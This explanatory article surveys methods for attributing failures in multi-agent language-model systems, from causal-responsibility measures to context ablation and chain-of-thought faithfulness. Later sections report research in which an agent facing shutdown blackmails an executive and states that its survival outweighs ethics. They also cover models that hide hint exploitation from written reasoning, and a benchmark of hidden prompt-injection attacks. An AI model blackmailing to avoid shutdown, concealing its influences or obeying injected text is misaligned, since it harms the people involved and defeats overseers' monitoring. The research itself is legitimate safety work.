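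Halpern's definition of causation gives odd answers when one agent reacts to another. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. The victim dies. The definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death because, with the assassin's choice of the wine held fixed, moving the antidote to the wine would have saved the victim. But the assassin would have seen the antidote in the wine and poisoned the water instead.

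Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore track each agent's information state, the information it bases its choice on. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would still have had the same information in the imagined run. Other changed actions count as supporting changes, or contingencies. The complete set of changes must also be as small as possible. Changing only the assassin's action would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice is no longer a cause. The rule suits language-model agents because their messages are mostly replies to other messages, so changing A's proposal would probably change B's answer too.

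Another of their examples shows how an agent could lower its own responsibility score by being more persistent. An assassin poisons the victim's water at the first opportunity and would have done so at the second if the water had still been clean. Saving the victim requires changing both actions, so the assassin's degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's measure is 1/2. An assassin who would have tried only once has a degree of 1. In the shop, an agent that would repeat the wrong refund after every rejection could likewise get a lower score than one that would make the mistake once.

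To prevent this, Triantafyllou and colleagues leave the agent's own supporting changes out of the count. For one cause, the agent's score is

m / (|A| + |W| − w)

where |A| is the number of actions in the cause, m is how many of them belong to the agent, |W| is the number of supporting changes and w is how many of those belong to the agent. The determined assassin now scores 1 / (1 + 1 − 1) = 1. The agent's degree of responsibility is a weighted average of its scores over all the causes of the outcome, whereas Chockler and Halpern's measure uses only the highest score.

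The team tested these ideas on Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes, with two rule-following agents playing against two opponents. For each of five game sizes, they examined 50 games that the agents lost or drew. In one small game that ended 0–0, they found 19 combinations of a cause and the changes that would have led to a win. The way they weighted these combinations affected which agent appeared more responsible.

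In at least half of the games where the agents took 12 actions, Halpern's definition included two or more actions in causes that should have been supporting changes. The but-for definition included three or more. Correcting this and the related violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a maximum total of 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. The team itself wrote the standard that the older definitions fail. The results show that the choice of definition can matter a great deal, but not which definition is right.

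Finding every cause also takes a lot of computation, since the number of possible combinations of changes grows very quickly. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search that mostly explores promising combinations. Once a set of changes turns the loss into a win, the search skips every larger set that contains it. In the card game Euchre with ten cards per player, it found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion. Both searches considered at most four changes at a time.

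Even 420,000 steps would take a lot of computation for a language-model agent, because each step needs a call to the model. *AUDITA* keeps the calculation manageable by examining only part of the incident. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), which covers software-controlled physical machines, estimates responsibility by sampling instead.

### The Shapley value

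The main alternative comes from the theory of cooperative games. The Shapley value starts with a total, here the increase in the probability of failure, and divides it among the agents. Imagine that all the agents begin by acting correctly and then switch, one at a time and in random order, to what they did in the actual run. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount by which its switch raises the probability of failure. With n agents,

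φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every group that excludes agent i, and v(S) is the probability of failure when the agents in S act as they actually did. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the agents in S come before i.

For the two reviewers, either approval is enough to cause the failure, so v is 0 for the empty group and 1 for every other group. B raises the probability of failure from 0 to 1 if it switches first, and adds nothing if it switches second, because the probability is already 1. B's average contribution is (1 + 0) / 2 = 1/2, and so is C's.

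If the shop requires both approvals, B adds 0 by switching first and 1 by switching second, so the average is again 1/2, but the degree of responsibility rises from 1/2 to 1. The next table compares the measures. For the elections, it divides the total among the people who voted for the winner, on the assumption that each could have voted for the loser.

| Case | Decisive alone? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
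|---|---|---|---|
| Either approval is enough, and both approve | No | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Both approvals are needed | Yes | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| 11–0 vote | No | 1/6 each | 1/11 each |
| 6–5 vote, winning side | Yes | 1 each | 1/6 each |
| Suzy and Billy | No | Suzy 1/2 or 1, Billy 0 | 1/2 each |

Shapley values are better for dividing a loss because they always add up to the total. The degree of responsibility is more useful for choosing a repair because a degree of 1 often means that correcting that agent alone would have prevented the loss. This isn't guaranteed, since Suzy can have a degree of 1 even though the bottle would have broken without her throw.

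The last row shows a more basic disagreement. The bottle breaks if either person throws, and the Shapley calculation uses only that fact, so it assigns Billy half the responsibility even though his stone never touched the bottle. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a related objection to methods that only compare outcomes when groups of agents are kept or removed. These methods omit how agents contribute in a particular run through what they write, pass on and reuse.

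The values also depend on what the agents outside the group do. The calculation above replaces their actions with correct ones, but one could also remove these agents or let them choose again. Shah's Causal Agent Replay lets the agent choose again, but it groups steps instead of agents. It keeps the steps in the group as they were and has the agent make the other decisions again.

Shah tested this on an artificial run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The expected total was 0.91, which implies that a fresh attempt at either step goes wrong 30% of the time. The probability of failure is then 0.09 with neither step fixed at its original mistake, 0.3 with one fixed and 1 with both fixed. Each step's exact Shapley value is therefore

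½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two wrong steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step. Testing each of the two separately while the other stayed wrong would have given each an effect of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. These effects add up to 1.4, about one and a half times the true total.

Three agents form only eight groups, so a developer could replay them all, but the steps of a 20-step run form more than a million groups. Shah therefore samples random orderings, which saves time but makes the estimates less precise.

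### Unknown models, chance and blame

All these calculations require a causal model, but nobody has the equations for language-model agents. A developer may know from the code that the software pays on either approval, but she does not know how B's decision depends on the wording of A's proposal. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume they know the agents' policies and the outcome of every random draw, and acknowledge that practical use would require dropping these assumptions. Replay can estimate some of the missing probabilities, but only for the situations that the developer recreates.

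Chance causes another problem that more data cannot solve. Suppose B approves half of all proposals at random, whatever the amount, and in this run it approved €40. If one random draw per run determines B's answer to any amount, B would certainly have approved €20 too. If B's answer to each amount depends on a separate draw, the chance that it would have approved €20 is 50%. Both models fit B's record equally well, however many runs it contains.

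Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between such models by adding an assumption, which they build in with a Gumbel-Max model. It implies that an observed result can change only if the alternative has become relatively more likely. Changing the amount doesn't affect B's chances of approving, so B would still have approved. This is reasonable, but neither a log nor a replay could confirm it, since a replay makes new random draws.

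An investigator usually has to infer the original draws too. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic averaged over ten guesses at the draws, their search came within 0.25 of the correct degrees of responsibility in more than 75% of runs. For many games, the search did not recover the correct degrees even when it ran long enough to find the exact degrees for each guess.

Finally, causal responsibility is not the same as blame. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. Nobody knows who has it. The one with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Blame in this sense is the responsibility that an agent should have expected before acting:

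blame = Σ over possible situations of (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in it)

The probabilities can describe what the agent believed or what it should have believed. It is hard to establish what a language model believed, but the log may show what information it had. Suppose C approves everything and B, given its prompt, should have put the chance of a wrong amount at 10%. If the amount is wrong, B's responsibility for the overpayment is 1/2, so its blame is 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. If the prompt included a warning that the policy was out of date, and B should have put the chance at 80%, its blame is 0.4, although its causal responsibility is still 1/2.

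Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the available alternatives, both of which they consider necessary for a moral judgement. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that responsibility may depend on an agent's capabilities, which would matter if B had no access to the current policy. The person who decided to require only one approval also gets no share of responsibility in any of these calculations, unless the developer models that decision as a variable.

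## Tracing a decision to the inputs behind it

A developer who knows that step 3 of the refund run went wrong still has to find out why A chose the outdated policy. A language model picks each action based on the text that the harness gives it, so the reason is often in that text. An input in the agent's context is responsible if the agent would have decided differently without it. At step 3, the responsible input is the outdated policy at the top of the search results.

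Since an agent's choices are partly random, the definition needs probabilities. Let c be the context, meaning everything in the model's prompt at that moment, let e be one part of it, and let a be the action that the agent took. Then

effect of e = P(a | c) − P(a | c without e)

Suppose A opens the outdated policy 90% of the time when it sees the original search results, but only 10% of the time after the developer removes that entry. The entry's effect is 80 percentage points. Each decision has its own responsible inputs. The €40 proposal at step 4 depends on the text of the policy A opened, and B's approval at step 5 depends on A's message.

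### Missing, degraded, buried or misleading

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, distinguish four faults in what an agent sees. Information can be missing, degraded, buried or "polluted", which here means misleading. Any of these could make A open the wrong policy, but the developer would have to fix different things:

| Fault | What A would see | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
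| Missing | Search results without the current policy | Add the current policy to the search index |
| Degraded | Shortened results that omit the policies' dates | Keep the dates when shortening |
| Buried | The current policy in 15th place, below drafts and old emails | Change the ranking |
| Misleading | The outdated policy in first place, with no sign that it is old | Delete or label it |

The developer has to test a missing input by adding it, because she can't remove something that A never saw. In this case, she adds the current policy to the results and checks whether A then opens it.

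Many of these faults come from the harness. Li and colleagues locate them in three places: where new information enters the context, where the harness shortens or summarises old information, and where agents pass information to each other. In one of their terminal tasks, the harness cut the middle out of a long source file, and the agent needed the missing part. In web research, an agent may find the decisive document early and then bury it under dozens of later search results. In software tasks, an agent can mistake an earlier assumption of its own for a fact about the code.

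### Removing or altering part of the context

The most direct method is to remove one part of the context at a time and have the model choose again. For a context with 30 parts and five samples for each, this takes 150 requests to the model. But if the search results contain two copies of the outdated policy, removing either one changes nothing because the other is still there. Removing every pair of parts as well would take another 2,175 requests.

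Removing a document also leaves the agent without the information it contained. If the developer deletes the outdated policy that A opened before step 4, A may guess an amount or search again. This would show that the document mattered, but not that A would have proposed €20 with the current policy. To find that out, she has to replace the outdated text with the current version.

ContextEvo, the system that Li and colleagues built, saves requests by testing only a few changes, which it chooses after reading the runs:

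1. A program scans each run for events such as shortened tool results and repeated reading of the same file.
2. A language model reads the run in pages of up to 90,000 characters, takes notes as it goes, and reconstructs what the agent saw at important decisions.
3. A judge compares failed runs with successful ones and proposes a fault and the part of the harness that caused it.
4. If the records don't settle the matter, the judge alters the context at one decision. It can remove a category of old content, keep only recent content or add a short note with the lost information. It then samples the agent's next action up to five times from the original context and up to five times from the altered one.
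5. An editor, also a language model, changes the harness if the evidence supports a change.

The fourth step takes at most ten requests. A typical run on the software tasks took about 104 turns, so ten complete runs would take about 1,000 requests. But the test covers only the next action. For example, when the harness cut the middle out of the source file, the agent went back and read the missing lines. With the full file it would presumably have done something else next, but the run might have ended the same way. Also, with five samples, even an increase from one in five to four in five could be chance.

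Some evidence suggests that the resulting changes help. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two rounds of changes raised scores on tasks the system had not learned from. Scores rose from 40.4% to 45.0% on terminal tasks, from 72.3% to 75.4% on software tasks and from 82.7% to 85.7% on web research. However, the software and web research gains amount to only two tasks out of 65 and three out of 98, and the agent attempted each task only once.

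Li and colleagues also left out parts of the method to see how much each contributed. After one round on the terminal tasks, the full method scored 43.1%, compared with 35.3% without the altered contexts and 26.2% without the page-by-page reading. These numbers are rough because there were only 26 tasks, but they suggest that the page-by-page reading helped at least as much as the altered contexts did. They acknowledge that their evidence doesn't establish how much any single change to the harness contributed to the scores.

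A context that helps an agent with one kind of task can hurt its performance on another. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 8 points lower on software tasks with the context changes learned on terminal tasks.

### Four ways to change an agent's history

The history is the part of the context that records what has happened so far, including the agent's own earlier words. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four ways to test its influence. Each is a counterfactual replay, backed by a replay certificate, in which only the history changes. The examples here apply them to B's approval at step 5:

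1. Repair the history. B sees a proposal of €20 instead of €40.
2. Re-attribute part of it. B sees the same €40, but as the customer's demand instead of A's proposal.
3. Replace it with other text of the same length. The replacement can be inert, such as an unrelated conversation, or idealised, such as a record of flawless refunds.
4. Insert an error. B sees a proposal of €40 in a run where A had correctly proposed €20.

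Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite the same experiment for repaired histories and inserted errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. They then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if an earlier mistake had made that total wrong.

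With a fully repaired history, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 must come from the length of the conversation. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect then. But accuracy fell even in these models as Sinha and colleagues inserted more errors into the history. Seeing their own past mistakes made the models more likely to make new ones. Asking the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns from the context reduced it.

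Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of the earlier answers were wrong, an important exception that Pakhomov and Nijkamp do not mention. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, or that it may help that the harness deletes their reasoning from earlier turns. Many current agents use reasoning models, so the effect may be weaker in them. Where earlier mistakes do make later ones more likely, a log with 20 mistakes may have fewer than 20 independent causes.

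### The same words from a different source

The experiment on re-attribution comes from Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and selected tasks in which the model carried on without correcting it. They then asked the model to check its reasoning. In some conditions, they also repeated the claim, character for character, in a message from the user, a tool result or a block of text labelled as memory. The table shows how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, in 30 tasks per row:

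| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Repeated by user | Repeated by tool | Repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, multiple-choice logic | 67% | 73% | 83% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |

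Pakhomov and Nijkamp give the result as an increase of 23 to 93 points. The original paper supports this range, but only for the best source in each of the ten combinations of model and task where the increase was statistically significant. In the other two combinations, including the multiple-choice row above, the largest increase was about 17 points and could be due to chance.

Chen, Su and colleagues also describe the claim as moving from one source to another, but it stayed in the model's reasoning and a copy appeared elsewhere. The repetition itself could have drawn attention to the error. To test this, they repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, which raised Qwen's rejection rate by only 7 points, compared with 53 for the memory block. Part of the gain did come from setting the claim apart, since enclosing the copy in neutral tags without naming a source raised the rate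 by 23 points.

The models criticised the claim more often, but their final answers did not improve significantly. They had often already reached the right answer without mentioning the error. This is a reason to measure the agent's decision rather than its comments when looking for a responsible input. If B complains about the €40 when it comes from the customer but approves it anyway, the source of the number isn't responsible for the approval.

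A second experiment by Chen, Su and colleagues gives clearer evidence that the source of a claim can affect a decision. They took tasks that the model had solved correctly and inserted the wrong claim in only one place. Qwen used the claim in its final answer 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from the user, a tool or memory. Adding one sentence that told the model to trust its memory without checking raised the rate for memory to 70%. The responsible input may therefore be an instruction far from the false information.

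### Replacing the history with other text

The third kind of change should separate the effect of a history's content from the effect of its length. *The Memory Curse* (2026) examines repeated social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by exploiting the others but all do better if they cooperate. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, replacing nearly all of an 80-round history with invented cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%, and weaker models' cooperation rose less.

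Since the history remained just as long, its length alone can't explain the lack of cooperation. But the replacement history contained examples of the behaviour the experimenters were measuring, so the agents may have cooperated either because the record of betrayals was gone or because they copied the good examples. A test with 80 rounds of irrelevant text could help distinguish these explanations.

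### When the error has also changed the world

In the dictionary task, the history is the only state. An agent with tools can also change files and databases, and those changes remain when somebody edits the history. Suppose that A reads the outdated policy and then enters a refund of €40 in the order database. The developer restores the run from just after that entry, deletes every trace of the policy from A's history and lets A continue. A reads the database and proposes €40 again. The developer might conclude that the policy had little influence, although A entered the €40 because of it.

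Let F(h, s) be the probability of failure when the agent continues with history h in an environment in state s. Write h₁ and s₁ for the history and state with the error, and h₀ and s₀ for those without it. The total effect of the error has two parts:

F(h₁, s₁) − F(h₀, s₀) = [F(h₁, s₁) − F(h₀, s₁)] + [F(h₀, s₁) − F(h₀, s₀)]

Editing the history while leaving the database unchanged measures only the part of the error's effect that comes through the history. If A fails 90% of the time with the error in both places, 80% with only the history repaired, and 10% with both repaired, this test measures an effect of 10 percentage points. The total effect is 80 points, and the other 70 come through the database.

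Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that even the first part can be hard to interpret, because a clean history and a damaged environment may never occur together in practice. In that situation, A would find a refund in the database that nobody had mentioned and might investigate it, which it would never do in a real run. To measure the total effect, the developer has to restart before the error or repair both the history and the database.

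An agent's earlier actions can strongly affect its later ones through the environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they started from the code their earlier work had left. ChainSWE attributes 48% of the later failures to this inherited code.

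### Comparing failures with the runs behind them

A developer can also count how often each kind of input appears across many failures, rather than experimenting on one run. This takes little effort, but the counts may only reflect how often the agent sees each kind of input. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found an example in their own analysis of ActBench, a collection of tests in which hidden attacks try to make agents act unsafely. They examined which kinds of input carried the successful attacks. Some attacks arrived in responses from services the agent had called, and others came from local sources (files, the agent's memory or descriptions of its tools).

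Of 9,199 successful attacks, 84.9% came through service responses. This looks like strong evidence that service responses are the most dangerous input. But 84.6% of the tasks delivered their attack that way in the first place:

| | Service responses | Local sources |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 225 (84.6%) | 41 (15.4%) |
| Runs with an attack | 13,500 | 2,460 |
| Successful attacks | 7,810 (84.9%) | 1,389 (15.1%) |
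| Share of attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 56.5% |

The last row, which divides the third by the second, shows almost no difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also adjusted for the type of attack and the kind of unsafe behaviour, and found that the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), so either kind of input could be the more dangerous one.

The order reverses when only runs in which the agent demonstrably saw the attack are counted, with success rates of 58.5% for service responses and 65.8% for local sources. Pakhomov and Nijkamp drew no conclusion in either direction, because they could find the moment when the agent first saw the attack in 97% of the service runs but only 69% of the local ones, and the local runs left out may differ from the rest.

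The shop's developer could easily make the same mistake. If 85% of wrong refunds followed a policy search, she would also need to know what share of correct refunds did. Even if the rates differ, the search may not be the cause, because A may search the policies mainly in difficult cases, which would go wrong more often anyway. She can use the difference to choose which input to test, but she still has to change that input and see whether A decides differently.

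### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers were already asking similar questions about agents without language models, such as programs that learn to play video games by trial and reward. These agents often take images as input, and researchers usually explained their decisions with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the chosen action. One way to make a saliency map is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the agent's preferences among actions change, and repeat across the whole image.

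A saliency map shows where the agent is sensitive, but a person still has to guess why. If the map for a driving agent highlights the car ahead, the agent may be keeping its distance from that car, or it may only be using the car to tell which lane it is in. To find out, one could move the car closer and see whether the agent slows down. In 2019, Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen used counterfactual changes to test explanations based on saliency maps. They concluded in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that the maps can suggest what to test but can't replace the test.

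Saliency maps also cover only the current input, and much of what an agent sees results from its own earlier actions. Once a crash is unavoidable, the map may highlight the car that is too close, but it doesn't show which earlier actions led there. Telling a user that the crash would not have happened in the left lane doesn't help if another car was blocking that lane. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) therefore searches for an alternative series of actions that the agent could have taken.

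ACTER takes the last k actions before a failure and searches for a replacement sequence that would have avoided it under the same conditions. An evolutionary algorithm starts with slightly altered copies of the original actions, keeps the best ones and repeatedly combines and alters them. It selects for sequences that change few actions, change them slightly, change recent ones and still work if conditions vary, for example if other cars behave differently. Since these aims conflict, the user gets several alternatives.

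In a driving simulation, Gajcin and Dusparic applied this to the last five actions before each of 247 crashes. ACTER found a way to avoid 89% of them, while the best of five simpler methods did so for 53%. The simpler methods were at a disadvantage because they could change only one action. When the other cars behaved differently, ACTER's alternatives still avoided the crash 85% of the time on average.

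The results were less useful in a second simulation, where the agent had to grow a tomato plant. ACTER found an alternative for all 62 failures. These alternatives would have saved the plant in the weather of the original run, which will not recur, but their reported success rate across simulated weather conditions was 0.0.

Gajcin and Dusparic also tested whether the explanations help people. Sixty participants, split into two groups, each studied ten crashes. One group saw ACTER's alternatives, and the other saw only which action to change. On new crashes without explanations, the two groups performed about equally well. They identified the right action in 42.6% and 42.2% of cases and found a correction in 17.0% and 18.5%, but the group that had seen the alternatives was significantly more confident.

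ACTER's search would be hard to apply directly to a language-model agent. The driving agent has five possible actions, so there are only 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. A language model can write any message or tool call, so something else, usually another language model, has to propose the alternatives.

A developer may also want to know how the agent's general behaviour would have to change, beyond a single run. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, look for the smallest such change that reaches a chosen level of performance. The rule by which an agent selects its actions is called its policy. Let π₀ be the original policy, J(π) the average reward that a policy π earns, and R the target. Their method, COUNTERPOL, looks for the policy that minimises

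|J(π) − R| + k · D(π₀ ‖ π)

The first term measures the distance from the target. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two policies choose actions, and k sets its weight.
Setting the target below the current performance also shows which changes would make the agent worse.

COUNTERPOL repeatedly runs the current policy, estimates its average reward and adjusts it slightly, until the reward is close enough to the target. In practice, the second term can keep the policy too close to the original, π₀, to reach the target. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore replace π₀ with the latest version after a fixed number of adjustments. This lets the policy reach more distant targets, but the formula then limits the change at each stage instead of the total change. The final policy may therefore differ from the original more than necessary.

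## Whether an explanation matches what the agent computed

Suppose the developer concludes from her tests on the refund run that A proposed €40 at step 4 because the policy it had read allows €40. If this explanation is right, she can replace the policy and expect A to propose €20 next time. If A took the €40 from somewhere else, replacing the policy won't change the amount, however reasonable the explanation sounds.

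### Three senses of "interpretable"

An explanation can be called interpretable because a person can follow it, because a person can check it against evidence, or because it is faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the decision.

An explanation can have some of these three properties and lack others. Suppose the customer's ticket had demanded €40, and A wrote before its proposal, "The policy allows €40, so I will propose €40." Anybody can follow that, and the developer can check the claim about the policy by opening the document, which does allow €40. But A may have copied the amount from the ticket and cited the policy only because refunds usually come with a justification. To find out, she could change the amount in the policy to €30, leave the ticket unchanged and have A decide again several times. If A keeps proposing €40, its explanation was easy to follow and partly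 checkable, but not faithful.

AgentRx's report that an agent miscounted T-shirts is easy to check, but it doesn't explain why the agent miscounted. A full record of the model's arithmetic would match what the agent computed, but it would contain billions of multiplications, too many for anyone to follow.

*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that an agent's plans and its reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications that did not determine what it did. It also criticises existing methods for not checking whether the evidence the agent had at the time supported each step of its reasoning. Such a check would catch A calling the policy current when the search results gave no date, but it would miss the copied €40, because the policy does support that amount.

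### What written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is the obvious place to look for the cause of a decision. To test how much it omits, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

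In a 2025 experiment of this kind, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026) repeated the design in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a model was trained predicted this rate better than its size did.

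These rates depend heavily on who or what grades the cases. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints about someone's opinion they agreed little more than chance would predict. Small differences between models therefore mean little, and the higher 2026 figures aren't enough to conclude that reasoning has become more faithful since 2025.

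The evidence in a log also depends on which text it contains, since many systems show users only the final answer and keep the reasoning separate. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched both texts for words related to it. In 55.4% of cases the words appeared only in the reasoning, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither text. A developer who stores only the final answers would lose most of the evidence. However, a word search detects only mentions of the hint. A model can mention a hint such as a professor's opinion, dismiss it and still be influenced by it.

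Questions with planted hints are far from an agent's usual work. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) studied agents that play poker in a simulator that supplies a correct action for every decision. The study checked separately whether an agent's stated conclusion followed from its reasoning and whether its action followed from that conclusion. The action contradicted the conclusion in only 0.7% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang extracted the conclusions from free text instead of an explicit tag, the apparent rate was 22% to 26%, mostly because of extraction errors. The conclusions followed less reliably from the reasoning. In a third of its interpretable errors, Haiku misapplied a rule it had stated itself, and 99.5% of these misapplications were too cautious.

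If A writes "I will propose €40", it will probably propose €40, but its reasons for choosing that amount are less certain. Even if its reasoning matches its action perfectly, the reasoning may be incomplete. A could have settled on €40 when it read the ticket, then reasoned flawlessly from the policy to the same amount.

### Resampling the reasoning

A developer can test a sentence of the reasoning in much the same way as a step of the run. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a method for this:

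1. Take a sentence Sᵢ from the model's reasoning, keep everything up to and including it, and let the model finish 100 times.
2. Cut the reasoning just before Sᵢ and let the model finish 100 times from there, so that it writes a new sentence Tᵢ in that place.
3. Keep only the second set of continuations in which Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ, according to a program that compares sentences.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

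The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers:

importance(Sᵢ) = D( p(answer | Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ) )

Suppose A's reasoning at step 3 contains the sentence "The top result is probably the current policy," and A opens the outdated policy in 90% of continuations that include that sentence. If A opens the outdated policy in only 40% of continuations where A says something else instead, the sentence's importance is about 0.75. If the rate is 88%, its importance is about 0.002.

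Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 pieces of reasoning by a 14-billion-parameter model on ten hard mathematics questions. In one question, the model had to count the binary digits in the base-16 number 66666. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the model's chance of reaching the correct answer of 19 rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, did not detect the importance of this sentence because the calculation hadn't happened yet. Across the 20 cases, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that carried out calculations.

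The average piece of reasoning had 144 sentences, so testing every sentence would take about 14,400 continuations. That is practical for one serious incident but not for every failed run. Like other counterfactual tests, the method has difficulty with overdetermination, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. They did not formally examine how models correct their own errors.

When a sentence is removed from a model's reasoning, the model often writes the same thing again a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts only continuations in which the idea never returns. The paper applies this stricter test to a scenario in which an agent reads a company's emails and learns that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. Sometimes the agent threatens to expose him. Its reasoning may include sentences that appear to state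 its motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

In four reasoning models, those sentences had almost no effect on whether the agent resorted to blackmail. Their importance was 0.001 to 0.003, about as small as the fall from 90% to 88% in the example above. They were also the easiest to remove permanently. Sentences that planned the threat had more influence. An investigator who quoted the survival sentence as the root cause would have given an easily understood explanation that the experiment doesn't support. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding from one scenario. A tendency towards self-preservation could still influence the model without depending on these sentences.

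They also inserted their own sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the models' reasoning, and the models mostly behaved as before. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced itself at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. So if the developer adds "I should check the date" to A's reasoning and A still opens the outdated policy, she can't conclude that the date was irrelevant.

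### The case for reading it anyway

The strongest argument for relying on written reasoning is that a model needs it for difficult tasks. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token, so for longer computations it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the computation as well as a report on it. Macar and colleagues make this argument for complex decisions, where a model may be unable to work out a plan without writing down its goals and conclusions. A model can more easily omit a hint from its written reasoning on a multiple-choice question, since it can follow the hint without working anything out.

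Reasoning text that omits an influence can still be informative. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a hint had influenced but that never mentioned the hint. They gave the first few sentences to the same model without the hint, let it finish 100 times, and repeated this with progressively more sentences. Across 40 questions, the hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, with no single sentence responsible. They call this "nudged" reasoning, in which the model does reason its way to the answer, but the hint biases which facts it recalls and how often it reconsiders. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

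A hidden influence is hard to attribute to one sentence, but a developer can find signs of it by comparing many runs. Macar and colleagues had a small model decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested a different ethnicity and gender. Models almost never mention such a bias, but differences in what the model wrote about the applicants statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in its decisions.

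*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mention the cues that influenced them significantly more often than models without reasoning training, even after allowing for false positives. But training can also make models less likely to disclose what influenced them. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, models that learned during training to exploit hints for a reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In 2026, developers still use these models' written reasoning to monitor them, but caution that it may be incomplete.

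The reasoning is therefore a good place for a developer to look for possible causes. If A writes that the top result is probably current, she can test that specific belief with a few replays. But she can't rule out the ticket just because A's reasoning never mentions it.

### Flagging unusual activations

Developers can examine a model's activations instead of the text it writes. Activations are the numbers the model computes in successive layers as it processes its input and chooses the next token. Developers can record them if they run the model themselves, but hosted services generally don't provide them.

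Naagarajan and Streif used activations to detect failed runs in SILENT-Bench, in addition to the attribution tests described earlier. Their detector learns only from successful runs. It takes the activations just before the agent acts at each step, a list of 4,096 numbers for the smaller Llama agent, and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number across the successful runs. The score of step t with activations hₜ is its distance from the mean, in standard deviations:

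zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ) / σ‖ / √d

Here d is the number of activations. A run's score is the score of its most unusual step.

They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

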